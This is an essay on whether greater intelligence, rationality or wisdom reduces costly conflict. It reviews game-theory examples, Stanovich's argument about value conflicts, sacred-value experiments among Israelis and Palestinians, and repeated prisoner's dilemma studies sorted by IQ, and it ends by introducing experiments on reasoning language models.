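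Some leaders have tried to profit from seeming unpredictable. Richard Nixon reportedly wanted North Vietnam to believe that he might do anything to end the war, an approach known as the madman theory. McManus (2021), in *Crazy Like a Fox?*, compared leaders with and without reputations for madness. The reputation made leaders worse at deterring challenges in general. It was sometimes harmful in crises too, though it could help under certain conditions. This is plausibly because a threat works only if the other side expects to be safe after giving in, and an unpredictable leader can't offer much assurance of that.

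There is a stronger case that guilt prevents conflict, because it makes promises credible instead of threats. In the earlier fishing example, a crew gained 2 by overfishing while the other held back. If the guilt of cheating a partner that had kept its word would outweigh this gain, the crew would rather hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. Two such crews that recognise each other can both get 3 without a fine or an outside authority. If only one crew is capable of guilt, the other will overfish. The guilt-prone crew will expect this and overfish too, leaving both with 1.

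## When conflict comes from differing values

Guilt can prevent conflict between two fishing crews because both dislike cheating a partner. In other disputes, people want different things and would still want them if they were calmer and better informed. Stanovich thinks several of the problems on Sternberg's list are like this, and concludes that greater intelligence, rationality or wisdom would not remove them.

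His argument runs as follows.

1. Some social problems have a target that nearly everyone accepts. For poverty and hunger, the target is zero.
2. Others are trade-offs between good things, such as clean air and economic output, and no level is best by everyone's standards.
3. People choose different levels because they weigh the goods differently, even when they agree on the facts.
4. Making people more intelligent or more rational would not make them weigh the goods alike.
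5. So someone who expects cleverer citizens to come round to his or her own preferred level is showing myside bias.

### Problems without an agreed target

Income inequality is Stanovich's main example of a trade-off. Economists usually measure it with the Gini index, which is higher where incomes are less equal, but nobody knows what number a country should aim for. Stanovich grants that the American figure looks too high. But when he wrote in 2018, Australia's figure was the same as the American one in 1985, when many Americans already complained about inequality. Sweden, which people often praise for its equality, had seen the largest rise since 1985 of any country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich nations. It is hard to say whether either country has a problem.

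Reducing one kind of inequality can increase another. In recent decades, inequality has risen within most rich countries but fallen in the world as a whole, and Stanovich suggests that trade and immigration contributed to both changes. An American who dislikes inequality may therefore have to choose between reducing it at home and reducing it worldwide. Even within the United States, the richest tenth has pulled away from the middle more than the middle has from the poor, and some policies that narrow one of these gaps may widen the other.

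People disagree even about whether the target for terrorism should be zero. Stanovich notes that John Kerry and Barack Obama both argued that Americans should get used to some terrorism to accommodate other values, such as globalisation, but many Americans reject that view.

The two kinds of problem are less distinct than the argument implies. Everyone would choose zero pollution if it required no sacrifice, and fighting poverty requires sacrifices too, such as higher taxes. People with different values can agree on an improvement that requires little sacrifice, then disagree about the next one if it requires much more. A problem may therefore start as the first kind and turn into the second.

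### Same facts, different choices

An example illustrates the third step. Ann and Ben live in a town with one factory, and the town must decide what share x of the factory's capacity to use. Ann and Ben agree that running it brings in income worth 100x and causes smoke damage of 100x². Ann gives a unit of damage the same weight as a unit of income, while Ben gives it twice the weight. Ann therefore scores each choice of x as 100x − 100x², and Ben scores it as 100x − 200x².

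| Share of capacity | Ann's score | Ben's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 21 | −28 |
| 50% (Ann's favourite) | 25 | 0 |
| 40% | 24 | 8 |
| 25% (Ben's favourite) | 18.75 | 12.5 |

If the factory runs at 70%, Ann and Ben would both gain from cutting back to 50%, and a cleverer town council might notice this. Between 50% and 25%, any change that helps one of them hurts the other, and no calculation can show which level is right. If the town compromises on 40%, each may complain that the problem is unsolved. Stanovich thinks many supposed social problems are compromises like this, in which neither side has completely won.

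People may also weigh the goods differently because a policy burdens some of them more than others. Stanovich has lived in several cities that raised the cost of driving to protect the environment. He writes that the charges pushed poorer people on to buses but did not affect his own behaviour.

To support the fourth step, Stanovich cites studies, mostly by Kahan and colleagues, in which knowing more or reasoning better did not bring people closer to agreement. But these studies are largely about factual questions, such as how dangerous global warming is, so they are weak evidence about values. Kahan's best-known result has also held up poorly in later tests. The surveys of ability and political attitudes are better evidence for this step, because they imply that people of exactly equal ability disagree about social questions almost as much as people in general do.

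The last step is convincing for Stanovich's own examples, a conservative who thinks that if everyone were intelligent, rational and wise, they would all be Republicans, and a liberal who thinks they would all be Democrats. But it is too strong as a general rule. An opponent of slavery in 1800 might have expected wiser people to agree, and might have had good arguments for this. Better reasoning does sometimes change what people want. The bias lies in assuming, without evidence, that it would change only what the other side wants.

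Stanovich ends with a speech that the philosopher Isaiah Berlin gave on receiving an honorary degree in Toronto. Berlin said that human values all come from a common nature but some clash, so people have to trade "so much liberty for so much equality". On this view, even one person can have conflicting values. If everyone in the town shared Ann's values, they would still have to give up some income for cleaner air. When people's values differ, they may also disagree about how much to give up, even though none of them has overlooked anything. Berlin concluded that people must compromise to prevent the worst.

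### Wisdom and open-mindedness

Sternberg proposed wisdom as a remedy. He defines it as using one's abilities and knowledge for a common good, which means balancing one's own interests against those of one's family, community, nation and the world, in both the short and long term. People can use intelligence for good or evil, but on this definition they cannot use wisdom for evil.

Stanovich objects that this definition of wisdom doesn't specify the right balance. He asks whether someone who gives half their concern to themselves and half to their family is more or less wise than someone who gives 80% to themselves, 10% to their nation and 10% to the world, and who could be the "godlike judge" to decide. He accepts that wisdom can suggest which way to shift the balance, since most people probably think too little about the future. It can also help people notice problems they had missed. But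 people on both sides of the debate about inequality already know which interests are at stake. Anyone who says wisdom would settle that debate is assuming the present balance is wrong, and probably that a wise person would shift it towards their own side.

In his closing editorial, Sternberg repeats the appeal to wisdom without answering this objection, though he could have answered part of it. He complains that policies which benefit a group now can harm the same group later, as failing to check climate change eventually would. Such a group has either misjudged its own interests or is caught in a social dilemma. Its members could see that a different policy would serve them better without first deciding how much strangers matter.

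Another paper in the symposium, *The Strengths of Wisdom Provide Unique Contributions to Improved Leadership*, describes wisdom as a way of reasoning in which people recognise uncertainty and the limits of their knowledge, consider diverse perspectives and look for ways to combine them. This definition doesn't favour any political party, but it doesn't specify the right balance either. Such reasoning might help Ann and Ben agree on 40% without a quarrel, but it couldn't show that 40% is better than 35%.

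Baron makes a similar case for actively open-minded thinking. Negotiators usually bargain over several things at once, such as pay and working hours, and ideally each side gives way on whatever matters more to the other. Baron expects people to do this more readily if they know the weaknesses of their own position. He adds that no party is likely to be right about everything, and that people who realise this are surely more willing to compromise.

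Baron offers these as plausible predictions but does not test them with an experiment. The closest evidence comes from the mock lawsuit, in which pairs who had first listed the weaknesses of their own case nearly always settled. But those students disagreed mainly about what a judge would award, so the result may not extend to people with different values.

### Hidden disagreements about facts

Political opponents disagree about facts as well as values, so Stanovich's claim that political division is by definition due to value conflict is too simple. Two voters may both want poor people to earn more, but disagree about how many of them would lose their jobs if the minimum wage rose. Baron thinks that voters in many countries, including some of the richest democracies, accept unsupportable theories about their problems and therefore back policies that harm them. Those voters could change their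 minds about a policy without changing their values.

The two kinds of dispute can be hard to tell apart. If Ben gave damage the same weight as Ann does but believed that the smoke did twice as much damage, his score would again be 100x − 200x², and he would still vote for 25%. A reliable measurement of the damage would then change his vote, which it would not do if he differed from Ann only in the weight he gave damage. Stanovich does not estimate how much of the disagreement about climate or inequality would survive agreement on the facts, so his argument shows that value conflicts exist but not how common they are.

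*Conflict Vs. Mistake*, a 2018 essay on Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex, contrasts two views of politics. Mistake theorists see the state as a patient and political opponents as doctors who disagree about the diagnosis. They value open debate and expect greater intelligence to lead to better policies. Conflict theorists see politics as a war between groups with opposed interests. They rely on passion and organisation to win it, and suspect that clever arguments against helping the poor are excuses for protecting the rich.

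Alexander divides both mistake theory and conflict theory into easy and hard versions. Easy mistake theorists blame stupid people for simple errors, while hard ones think that the questions are complicated and the evidence is limited. Easy conflict theorists blame villains, while hard ones see a clash between worldviews that each make sense, such as one that favours spreading modern industrial civilisation and one that favours preserving traditional cultures. In these terms, Stanovich is a hard conflict theorist about inequality and a mistake theorist about vaccine refusal. Alexander tentatively concluded that conflict theory was probably the less helpful view in general, but he was less sure of this than he had been.

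Alexander collected readers' objections in Slate Star Codex's *Highlights From The Comments On Conflict Vs. Mistake*. One reader compared conflict and mistake theorists to carpenters arguing over whether nails or screws hold wood together, when buildings contain both. Alexander replied that he had exaggerated both views on purpose and that everyone combines them to some degree. Another reader pointed out that the original essay linked mistake theory with problems such as rent-seeking, in which people use political influence to enrich themselves. Those problems fit conflict theory better because they arise when people in power and the public want different things.

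A post on the blog Omniorthogonal objected that Alexander portrayed conflict theorists as dreamers hoping for a final revolution, when most politically active people regard conflict as an ordinary part of life. It also rejected Alexander's hope of handling opposed interests without conflict, on the grounds that wars, lawsuits and coin tosses are all ways of settling conflicts, though some do much less damage than others.

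A commenter named John Schilling argued that mistake theorists need not deny that people are selfish. In almost all real conflicts, he wrote, a negotiated deal would be best for everyone, so people who fight instead of negotiating are usually making a mistake. Schilling separates the question of whether people want different things from the question of whether they have to fight about it. But he is too quick to call the fight a mistake, because private information or an inability to make binding promises can lead states to fight even when neither has made an error.

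The economist David Friedman suggested that which theory is better depends on how good existing policies are. If they are so bad that almost everyone would gain from changing them, the main task is to persuade people of this. If they are close to the best available, the remaining disputes are about whose gains should count for more. For example, when the factory runs at 70% of capacity, Ann and Ben only need to notice that they would both gain from a cut, but between 50% and 25% they have a real conflict.

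### How differing values can help

People with different values may find it easier to make a deal than people who want the same thing. Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a port and a river. A values the port at 80 and the river at 20, while B values the port at 20 and the river at 80.

| Agreement | A's score | B's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Split both prizes evenly | 50 | 50 |
| A takes the port and B takes the river | 80 | 80 |

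By trading, each state gets 80 instead of 50, which raises their combined score from 100 to 160. The extra 60 comes from the difference in their values. If both states valued the port at 80 and the river at 20, their scores would add up to 100 however they divided the prizes, so one could gain only at the other's expense.

Two sides can also agree to a trade like this despite errors that would prevent an even split. Suppose the winner of a war would take both prizes, each side would lose 10 by fighting, and each believes it has a 70% chance of winning. Each then expects 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 from war. Both would reject an even split worth 50 but accept the trade, even though at least one of them is too optimistic.

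To find the trade, each side has to learn what the other cares about. But each may hide its real priorities, because A could get more for giving up the river if B thought that A badly wanted it. Greater intelligence might help them find a trade, but it could also help them bluff.

Cavatorta, Groom and Sher (2025), in *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict*, looked for trades of this kind between Israelis and Palestinians. They considered eight issues, including settlements, prisoners, holy sites and capital cities. A peace deal could change or keep the current arrangement on each issue, which makes 2⁸ = 256 possible deals. In spring 2022, 679 Israelis and 1,197 Palestinians each ranked eight of these deals and then placed the status quo in their ranking. The researchers used the rankings to estimate how much each population valued each change.

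Israelis and Palestinians valued most changes in opposite ways, but on average both preferred 55 of the 256 deals to the status quo. All 55 included Palestinian recognition of Israel as the nation-state of the Jewish people, the change Israelis wanted most. The deal with the highest joint gains combined this recognition with freedom of movement, open access to holy sites and the release of some prisoners. It did not change settlement building or Israel's military control.

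These results describe average preferences before the war that began in October 2023. Even then, a quarter of the Israelis ranked the status quo above every deal they saw. Experience of the violence seemed to make agreement harder. Only 23 deals (29 in the paper's conclusion) were acceptable to both Palestinians and Israelis with such experience, compared with 99 for Palestinians and other Israelis. The method also assumes that a gain on one issue can make up for a loss on another, which some people deny.

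### Spite

Spite has to be extreme on at least one side to rule out every settlement in the earlier land dispute, but milder spite still narrows the settlement range of 20. Suppose that each side subtracts *s* times the other's gain from its own. With 50 and 30 as what A and B expect from war, A will accept a share x of the land if

x − s(100 − x) ≥ 50 − 30s

which means that x must be at least (50 + 70s) / (1 + s). B will accept the same division if

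(100 − x) − sx ≥ 30 − 50s

which means that x must be at most (70 + 50s) / (1 + s). The width of the settlement range is the difference between these limits:

(70 + 50s − 50 − 70s) / (1 + s) = 20(1 − s) / (1 + s)

If s is 0.5, the range runs from about 56.7 to 63.3, a width of about 6.7. If s is 1, the width is zero, and the only division left, 60 for A and 40 for B, is no better than war for either side. Each side then cares only about the gap between them, which stays the same if each loses 10 in a war.

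Even moderate spite leaves less room for error. With s at 0.5, the two sides can settle only if their estimates of A's chance of winning are within about 6.7 percentage points of each other, instead of 20. Greater intelligence might help them make better estimates, but would not in itself make them less spiteful. With goodwill, if each side added half of the other's gain to its own, they could settle with estimates up to 60 points apart.

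Clifton also argues that conflict is less bad for spiteful agents because they enjoy the harm it does to their opponents. He thinks pure spite is unlikely but that competition can encourage milder forms. If success depends on doing better than an opponent, an agent can gain by harming the opponent even if it also loses something. Clifton suggests that evolution may have favoured spite for this reason, and that some ways of training AI systems might too.

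Clifton also describes unforgiving agents, which would rather punish an opponent indefinitely than accept anything but their preferred settlement. Two such agents with different preferred settlements would fight no matter how well they understood each other.

### Values that people refuse to trade

Some people hold values they refuse to give up for any material benefit. Psychologists call these sacred values, though they need not be religious. Earlier laboratory studies, mostly of North American students, suggested that people would compromise on such values if the stakes were high enough. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (2007), Ginges, Atran and colleagues tested this with people living through a real conflict.

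Ginges and colleagues surveyed 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom supported Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All opposed the compromises they were asked about, but only some considered the issue sacred. For example, 46% of the settlers said that the Jewish people must never give up part of the Land of Israel, however great the benefit. The researchers call such people moral absolutists. Just over half of the students and most of the refugees were absolutists on the issues put to them.

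The researchers randomly gave each person one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. These are the versions from one of the experiments with settlers.

| Version | Terms |
| --- | --- |
| Basic | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank and takes in no refugees, and there are two states |
| Material offer | The same, and the United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years |
| Symbolic concession | The same, and the Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them |

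As an economist would expect, the material offer reduced anger and support for violent opposition among settlers and students who did not consider the issue sacred. Among the absolutists in all three groups, it increased both. In some experiments, the added benefit was a life of peace and prosperity instead of money, and the absolutists still reacted badly.

The symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists. They roughly halved the odds that a student would express intense anger and disgust at the deal, and cut by three quarters the odds that a settler would strongly support a violent response. Among refugees, they roughly halved the odds of feeling joy at news of a suicide attack. The concessions did not seem to make people more confident that the deal would succeed, so they probably did not work by making peace look more likely.

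People may react differently to a real treaty than to a hypothetical one in a survey. The researchers also used one-sided tests, which make it easier to reach statistical significance. Even so, the fall in settlers' average support for violence after the symbolic concession was not significant at the usual level. But the material offer backfired in several separate experiments on both sides of the conflict, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

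The reaction to material offers may be rational, although Ginges and colleagues call it irrational. A refusal to sell at any price explains why the money did not reduce opposition, but not why it increased it. Perhaps a settler would consider it worse for Israel to sell the land than to give it up for nothing, just as someone might donate a kidney to a friend but be insulted by an offer to buy it. The payment would then make the deal worse by the settler's own values. Others may have inferred that a deal that needs a $100 billion incentive must be a bad one. These explanations fit the offers of money better than the offers of peace and prosperity.

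Atran, one of the researchers, describes a similar reaction in *What Sustains Wars* (2025). He says that sanctions against Iran's nuclear programme only increased support for it among some Iranians, mostly religious people in rural areas who backed the government. He also describes research in which people who felt socially excluded began to treat values as sacred that had previously been important to them but not sacred. If exclusion has this effect, isolating an opponent could make a negotiable dispute harder to settle by negotiation.

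Atran's historical examples are harder to interpret. In May 1940, before Britain had finished evacuating its army from Dunkirk, its War Cabinet decided not to negotiate with Germany. Atran attributes this largely to devotion to the nation and its values. But he admits that Britain may also have doubted that Germany would keep an agreement, in which case refusing to negotiate could have been an ordinary response to a commitment problem.

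People who reject money may still accept a concession that recognises what they hold sacred. *Reframing Sacred Values*, which draws on surveys and interviews with Israeli and Palestinian leaders, suggests ways to overcome such barriers by presenting the issues differently. Ginges and colleagues quote two interviews from June 2006. Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas leader, said that if Israel apologised for what happened to the Palestinians in 1948, the two sides could talk about negotiating over the right of return. Isaac Ben Israel, a former Israeli general, said that Israel could deal with Hamas once it felt that Hamas had recognised its right to exist as a Jewish state. Hamad also spoke of a Palestinian state within the 1967 borders, but each man first wanted a symbolic concession from the other side.

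## Whether more intelligent people cooperate and bargain better

Hamad and Ben Israel each asked the other side to make the first concession. Conceding first is less risky when the parties will keep meeting, because a side that gets nothing in return can stop cooperating next time. Experiments on such repeated dealings provide the best evidence that intelligence helps people avoid damaging conflict.

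### Why repetition can make cooperation pay

In the earlier fishing example, overfishing always earned more in a single season. Each crew got 3 if both held back, 1 if both overfished and 5 if it alone overfished.

Now suppose that after every season there is a probability δ that the crews will share the water for another. Each crew holds back until the other overfishes, and from then on it overfishes for good. On average there will be 1/(1 − δ) seasons, counting the current one, so a crew can expect:

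- from always holding back: 3/(1 − δ)
- from overfishing now and ever after: 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that holding back is at least as good as cheating if 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. When δ is exactly 1/2, the crews can expect one more season after this one, so the 2 a crew gains by cheating now equals the 2 it can expect to lose later.

An impatient crew will cooperate only if the chance of meeting again is higher. If it values next season's catch at 80% of this season's and the chance of another season is 0.6, the crew will cheat because the product, 0.48, is too low.

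Even patient crews may not trust each other enough to start holding back. When δ is 0.75, a crew that holds back until cheated expects 12 against another crew like itself and 3 against one that always overfishes. A crew that always overfishes expects 8 against a crew that holds back until cheated and 4 against another that always overfishes. Holding back at first is therefore better only if the chance that the other crew will do the same is above one fifth.

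Intelligence could help a crew cooperate in several ways. The crew has to see that it will lose more from cheating than it gains, learn what the other crew is likely to do, and stick to its plan every season even when it could make a quick gain.

### Groups sorted by intelligence

Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, studied students at the University of Warwick to test whether more intelligent people cooperate better. The students first took Raven's test, in which people complete abstract patterns. Two days later they played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the high scorers in one session and the low scorers in another. The researchers didn't tell the students how they had formed the groups, and when they later asked about 100 of them, only one or two guessed correctly.

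If both players cooperated, they got 48 points each, and if both defected, they got 25 each. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the other player got 12. After each round, there was a 75% chance of another with the same partner. Players got a new partner whenever a match ended, and they kept playing for 45 minutes.

The two kinds of group cooperated at similar rates at first. Over the session, cooperation rose to between 80% and 90% in the high-scoring groups but stayed at about 40% in the low-scoring ones. The high scorers do not seem to have been nicer people, since in a questionnaire afterwards the two groups were about equally likely to say they cooperated because it felt right or made them feel nice.

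Much of the gap arose because low scorers more often defected straight after a round in which both players had cooperated. This gained them 2 points but put cooperation in the rest of the match at risk. When a partner defected, players in both groups nearly always defected in return, high scorers at least as often as low scorers.

Small differences of this kind add up. Suppose that each player has a 5% chance of slipping after any round of mutual cooperation. A match lasts four rounds on average, so a pair that starts well has to get through three more rounds, which means six choices without a slip. The chance of that is 0.95⁶, or 74%. With a 15% chance of slipping, it is 0.85⁶, or 38%. (These error rates are invented.)

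Proto and colleagues compare the slips to goal neglect, in which someone can state a rule but fails to apply it. In the standard test, people see pairs of letters and numbers and must read out only the letters on the right until a minus sign appears, which means they should switch to the left. People with lower intelligence scores more often keep reading from the right, even though they know what the sign means.

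Some of these defections may have been deliberate. Proto and colleagues count them as errors because defecting was not the best choice under any of the strategies they identified. But a player who took 2 points may have hoped the partner would forgive it, or bet that the match was about to end.

Other games support the explanation. In a stag hunt, two players do best by both hunting the stag, and neither can gain by abandoning the hunt. High- and low-scoring groups did equally well at it. They also got similar payoffs in a game where the fair solution was to take turns, though the high scorers worked out the turn-taking sooner. The gap reappeared in a third game, where a player could again profit immediately by breaking a good arrangement. If high scorers had just tried harder or liked cooperating more, they would probably have done better in all three games.

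The benefit of intelligence also depended on the chance of another round. When the researchers cut it from 75% to 50%, most groups of both kinds cooperated little, so most of the intelligent groups missed an outcome that would have nearly doubled their earnings. Cooperation was still worthwhile. By the same reasoning as for the fishing crews, permanent retaliation can sustain it at these payoffs if δ is at least (50 − 48)/(50 − 25), or 0.08. But players needed more trust in their partners. If some partners cooperate until someone defects and the rest always defect, it pays to start by cooperating when the first group makes up at least 16% of partners at a 75% chance of another round, and at least 38% at a 50% chance. Proto and colleagues conclude that intelligent players are not unconditional cooperators.

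Practice explains part of the original gap. High scorers decided faster, so they fitted more matches into 45 minutes. In the last five matches, fewer than 5% of them used a strategy of always defecting, compared with 44% of low scorers, who would have earned 28% more by cooperating conditionally. When the researchers compared the groups after equal numbers of rounds, the gap was smaller but still large, at 21% and 43%.

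Personality mattered less than intelligence. Proto and colleagues sorted other students by agreeableness, and the more agreeable groups cooperated about 10 percentage points more in the first round. This gap had mostly closed by the end, as the less agreeable students learned that cooperating benefited them. Unexpectedly, groups high in conscientiousness (being organised, dutiful and careful) cooperated less than groups low in it. The researchers attributed this to caution, since cautious players are reluctant to risk being the only one to cooperate.

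Experimenters cannot randomly assign intelligence, so some other factor that correlates with high Raven scores might explain the results. That factor would have to make no difference at the start, matter more as the players learned, and matter mainly when players had to resist temptation. Intelligence fits this pattern better than most of the alternatives.

### Mixed company

People usually live among others of varying ability. At Warwick, Proto and colleagues also ran sessions that mixed high and low scorers. Cooperation rose among both groups, and the mixed sessions did not differ significantly from those with only high scorers. Being in a session of low scorers reduced a player's payoff by about 3.5 points a round.

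*Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2022) repeated the comparison with 214 people in Heidelberg. Even the low-scoring groups learned to cooperate, but more slowly and less completely. In the first 20 matches they cooperated about 22% less often than mixed groups, and they did not catch up later. High-scoring groups cooperated about 10% more often than mixed groups at first, but this difference disappeared. Mixing raised cooperation and earnings overall, though the low scorers gained and the high scorers lost a little.

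This is better evidence about cause than the Warwick comparison between high and low scorers, because people of similar ability did better or worse depending on their partners. The intelligence of one's partners matters, whatever other traits high scorers may share.

High scorers in mixed groups also became less willing to resume cooperating after a partner defected. Proto and colleagues explain this with a model in which players adjust their strategies to the error rate around them. The more often partners make mistakes, the less a forgiving strategy earns. A high scorer can therefore teach others to cooperate, but may also turn a single mistake into prolonged mutual defection.

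In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found that people cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma when they had information about each other's intelligence, because the more intelligent players trusted lower-ability partners less. In one version of a game where the two players prefer different ways of coordinating, the more intelligent players tried to force their preferred outcome, and coordination fell. By contrast, students in two early sessions at Warwick learned their own scores and the session's average, and they behaved much like students in the other sessions.

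### Universities and truck drivers

Experiments outside these laboratories show a similar pattern. In *Are smarter groups more cooperative?*, Jones (2008) gathered 36 repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments run at American universities between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5–8% more often for every additional 100 points in their university's average SAT score.

The result held up in several statistical checks, but it comes from comparing universities, not individual people. Universities with high scores also tend to have richer students, who may be more used to dealing with people they can trust. Al-Ubaydli, Jones and Weel tested the players themselves. Pairs with a higher average IQ were more likely to reach joint cooperation, and players with high IQs were more likely to return a partner's cooperation in the second round.

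In *Cognitive skills affect economic preferences, strategic behavior, and job attachment*, Burks, Carpenter and colleagues (2009) studied 1,066 trainees at an American trucking company rather than students. Those with higher IQs were more patient, more often choosing a larger payment later over a smaller one sooner. Repeated cooperation requires the same kind of patience.

The trainees also played a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moved first. The first player could send $5 to the second, who could send back anything up to $5, and the researchers doubled whatever either sent. The players met only once, so a second player who wanted only money would keep everything, and a first player who expected this would send nothing.

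In fact, 67% chose to send the $5. Second players sent back $3.73 on average, which was doubled to $7.46, so first players who sent money made an average profit of almost 50%. Trainees with higher IQs were more likely to send money, and they were better at predicting how many others would. They sent it partly because it was a good investment. When Burks and colleagues controlled for attitudes to risk and for how much people expected to get back, the link between IQ and sending money was smaller and only weakly significant.

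That explanation does not work for the second players, who lost money by repaying. Those with higher IQs sent back more after receiving $5 and less after receiving nothing. Burks and colleagues suggest that more intelligent people may be better at learning norms of reciprocity, which usually benefit those who follow them because people deal with each other repeatedly. The researchers controlled for schooling, income, age, race, gender and personality, but something they did not measure could still explain the correlation.

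### When thinking ahead undermines cooperation

In a single round, the same ability could favour defection, since the fishing crews overfish once they do the calculation. A fixed end date has the same effect when the rounds repeat. If both crews know they will share the water for exactly ten seasons, neither has a reason to hold back in the tenth. Their choices in the ninth season then can't affect the tenth, so neither has a reason to hold back in the ninth, and so on back to the first. Two crews that never thought of this might earn 3 each for most of the ten seasons, while two that reason perfectly, and know this about each other, earn 1 each from the start.

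There is some evidence that people behave like this. Proto and colleagues cite a 2009 experiment by Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij on the centipede game, in which two players take turns to pass on a growing sum or stop and take the larger share. If the first player reasons back from the last turn, they should stop at once, even though both players would get more if they passed for a while. People with more training or skill in this kind of reasoning made choices closer to that prediction.

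The more intelligent truck drivers, by contrast, were more trusting in a one-off game than a purely selfish reasoner would be, and they repaid trust more generously. So greater intelligence does not reliably lead people to defect in one-off games. A skilled reasoner who expects others to reason selfishly will defect, but one who correctly predicts that most strangers are trustworthy can profit by trusting them.

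### Dividing a sum and enlarging it

Players in these games can only choose between fixed options, whereas negotiators can also look for new ones. Researchers call bargaining distributive when one side's gain is the other's loss, as in haggling over a used car, and integrative when the sides can increase their total gain. The trade in which state A took a port and state B a river was integrative.

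Intelligence could prevent costly conflict mainly by helping people find agreements that leave both sides better off. Skill at haggling doesn't do this, because a clever buyer may get a car for less, but the seller then loses the same amount. If all buyers and sellers improved equally at haggling, neither side would gain on average.

*On the role of personality, cognitive ability, and emotional intelligence* (Sharma, Bottom and Elfenbein, 2013) is a meta-analysis of how well personal traits predict three negotiation outcomes: what each negotiator earned, what both earned together, and how satisfied each side was. Cognitive ability and emotional intelligence (skill at recognising, understanding and managing emotions) each predicted more than one of these outcomes. So did many personality traits, but conscientiousness, one of the five broad traits that psychologists usually measure, predicted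 none. The links were stronger in real settings than in the laboratory. These findings challenged the long-standing view that personal traits hardly affect negotiations.

Barry and Friedman's *Bargainer Characteristics in Distributive and Integrative Negotiation* (1998) shows that the link between intelligence and bargaining success depends on which outcome one measures. Management students bargained in two simulations. Their cognitive ability made no difference when they were dividing a fixed sum, but it was markedly related to joint gains when they could gain by trading. Agreeable and outgoing students did worse at dividing a fixed sum, especially if they had not set themselves high targets.

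Later results on joint gains are weaker. Schlegel, Mehu and colleagues (2017), in *Sense and sensibility*, reviewed four earlier studies, all of which had linked intelligence to higher joint gains, but the effects were small. They then ran an experiment in which 65 pairs played a recruiter and a new employee. Each pair had half an hour to agree on eight points, including salary and holidays. Their interests were directly opposed on two points, and on two others they wanted the same thing without knowing it. On the remaining four, both could gain if each gave way on what mattered less to them. The players earned real money according to the contract they signed.

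The ability to recognise emotions in short video clips predicted the results better than general mental ability, which was unrelated to them. Pairs who were good at recognising emotions earned more together, and people who were good at it seemed more cooperative and likeable to their partners. At least some of the extra money went to those partners. With so few pairs, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit of intelligence, so it does not contradict the earlier studies. But it suggests that people find a good trade partly by noticing what the other person cares about, which IQ tests do not measure.

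Reviews of the field differ more in tone than in content. *Individual Differences in Negotiation*, published in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, concludes that intelligence and creativity consistently help people reach agreements that benefit both sides, but that the strongest predictors of success are positive expectations and feeling comfortable with negotiation, both of which people can change. A later review with the same title by Elfenbein (2021) describes the results on personal differences as relatively weak.

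These studies look at people who are already negotiating. Intelligence might also affect whether people negotiate at all, but *Personality Traits and Cognitive Abilities in Conflict Management*, which sorted people by how they usually handle disputes, offers little evidence of that. Among 414 people in hospitality, reasoning ability did not differ significantly between those who collaborate, compromise, give in, avoid the dispute or insist on their own way. But in a sample of 97 people from the general population, those who compromise had larger vocabularies than those who give in.

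### Crime, war and presidents

People convicted of violent offences score lower on IQ tests, on average, than other people. People sometimes cite this as evidence that low intelligence causes conflict on a larger scale, but poverty, neglect, exposure to lead and head injuries can all lower a child's score and make violence more likely. More intelligent offenders may also be better at avoiding conviction. Comparing brothers who grew up together removes much of the influence of family background, but not the effect of an injury to only one of them.

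Part of the link may still be causal. Someone who does badly at school has fewer ways to earn a living and so less to lose, and someone who finds it hard to foresee consequences may be quicker to throw a punch. Even so, the great majority of people with low scores never commit a violent crime. Some violence is also not costly conflict in the sense used here. A bar fight usually leaves both men worse off, but a successful robbery leaves the robber better off, and greater intelligence might make him more successful at it.

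In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker makes the more ambitious claim that many kinds of violence have declined over history, partly because people have become better at abstract reasoning. He argues that people who can reason hypothetically find it easier to imagine themselves in someone else's position, and harder to defend a rule that favours only their own group. He cites the truck driver study and Jones's comparison of universities as support.

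As Stanovich describes the argument, murder, domestic violence, child abuse and hate crimes have all fallen, including during the century in which IQ scores rose. Stanovich and Pinker both think the spread of scientific thinking helped to raise the scores. If so, schooling and science may have reduced violence in other ways too, and the rise in scores would be partly a by-product.

The rise in IQ scores and the decline in violence line up only loosely in time. Violence was falling long before anyone took an IQ test, so the measured rise cannot explain the earlier decline, although reasoning may have been improving then as well. In the United States, the murder rate roughly doubled between the early 1960s and 1980, while IQ scores kept rising. Better abstract reasoning may have reduced violence throughout, but if so, other influences outweighed it during those years.

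The statisticians Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb raised a different objection, about war. A few rare, very deadly wars account for a large share of all war deaths, so a long gap between them is weak evidence that anything has changed. For example, if wars on the scale of the Second World War broke out at random once a century on average, the chance of an 80-year stretch without one would be e^(−0.8), or about 45%. This is a good reason not to credit rising intelligence for the absence of a third world war. The objection is less of a problem for the decline in murder, because murder totals do not depend on a few enormous events.

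One president's judgement can decide whether a country fights, but historians' ratings of American presidents don't show whether the more brilliant ones are better at keeping the peace. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, who wrote *Intellectual Brilliance and Presidential Performance* for Sternberg's symposium, found that presidents with greater intellectual brilliance, as judged from biographical material, tend to get higher ratings. Ratings also tend to be higher for presidents who served longer and whose country was at war for more of those years, so a high rating doesn't mean that a president kept the peace. There have also been fewer than fifty presidents, and a president's success may affect how brilliant he later seems.

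## Whether language models that reason more cooperate more

Language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Some, known as reasoning models, work through a problem in writing before they answer. Researchers can give the same game hundreds of times to models that reason a lot and models that reason little, and clear their memory after each trial. They can't run a similar experiment on presidents, because they can't rerun a presidency with a more intelligent president.

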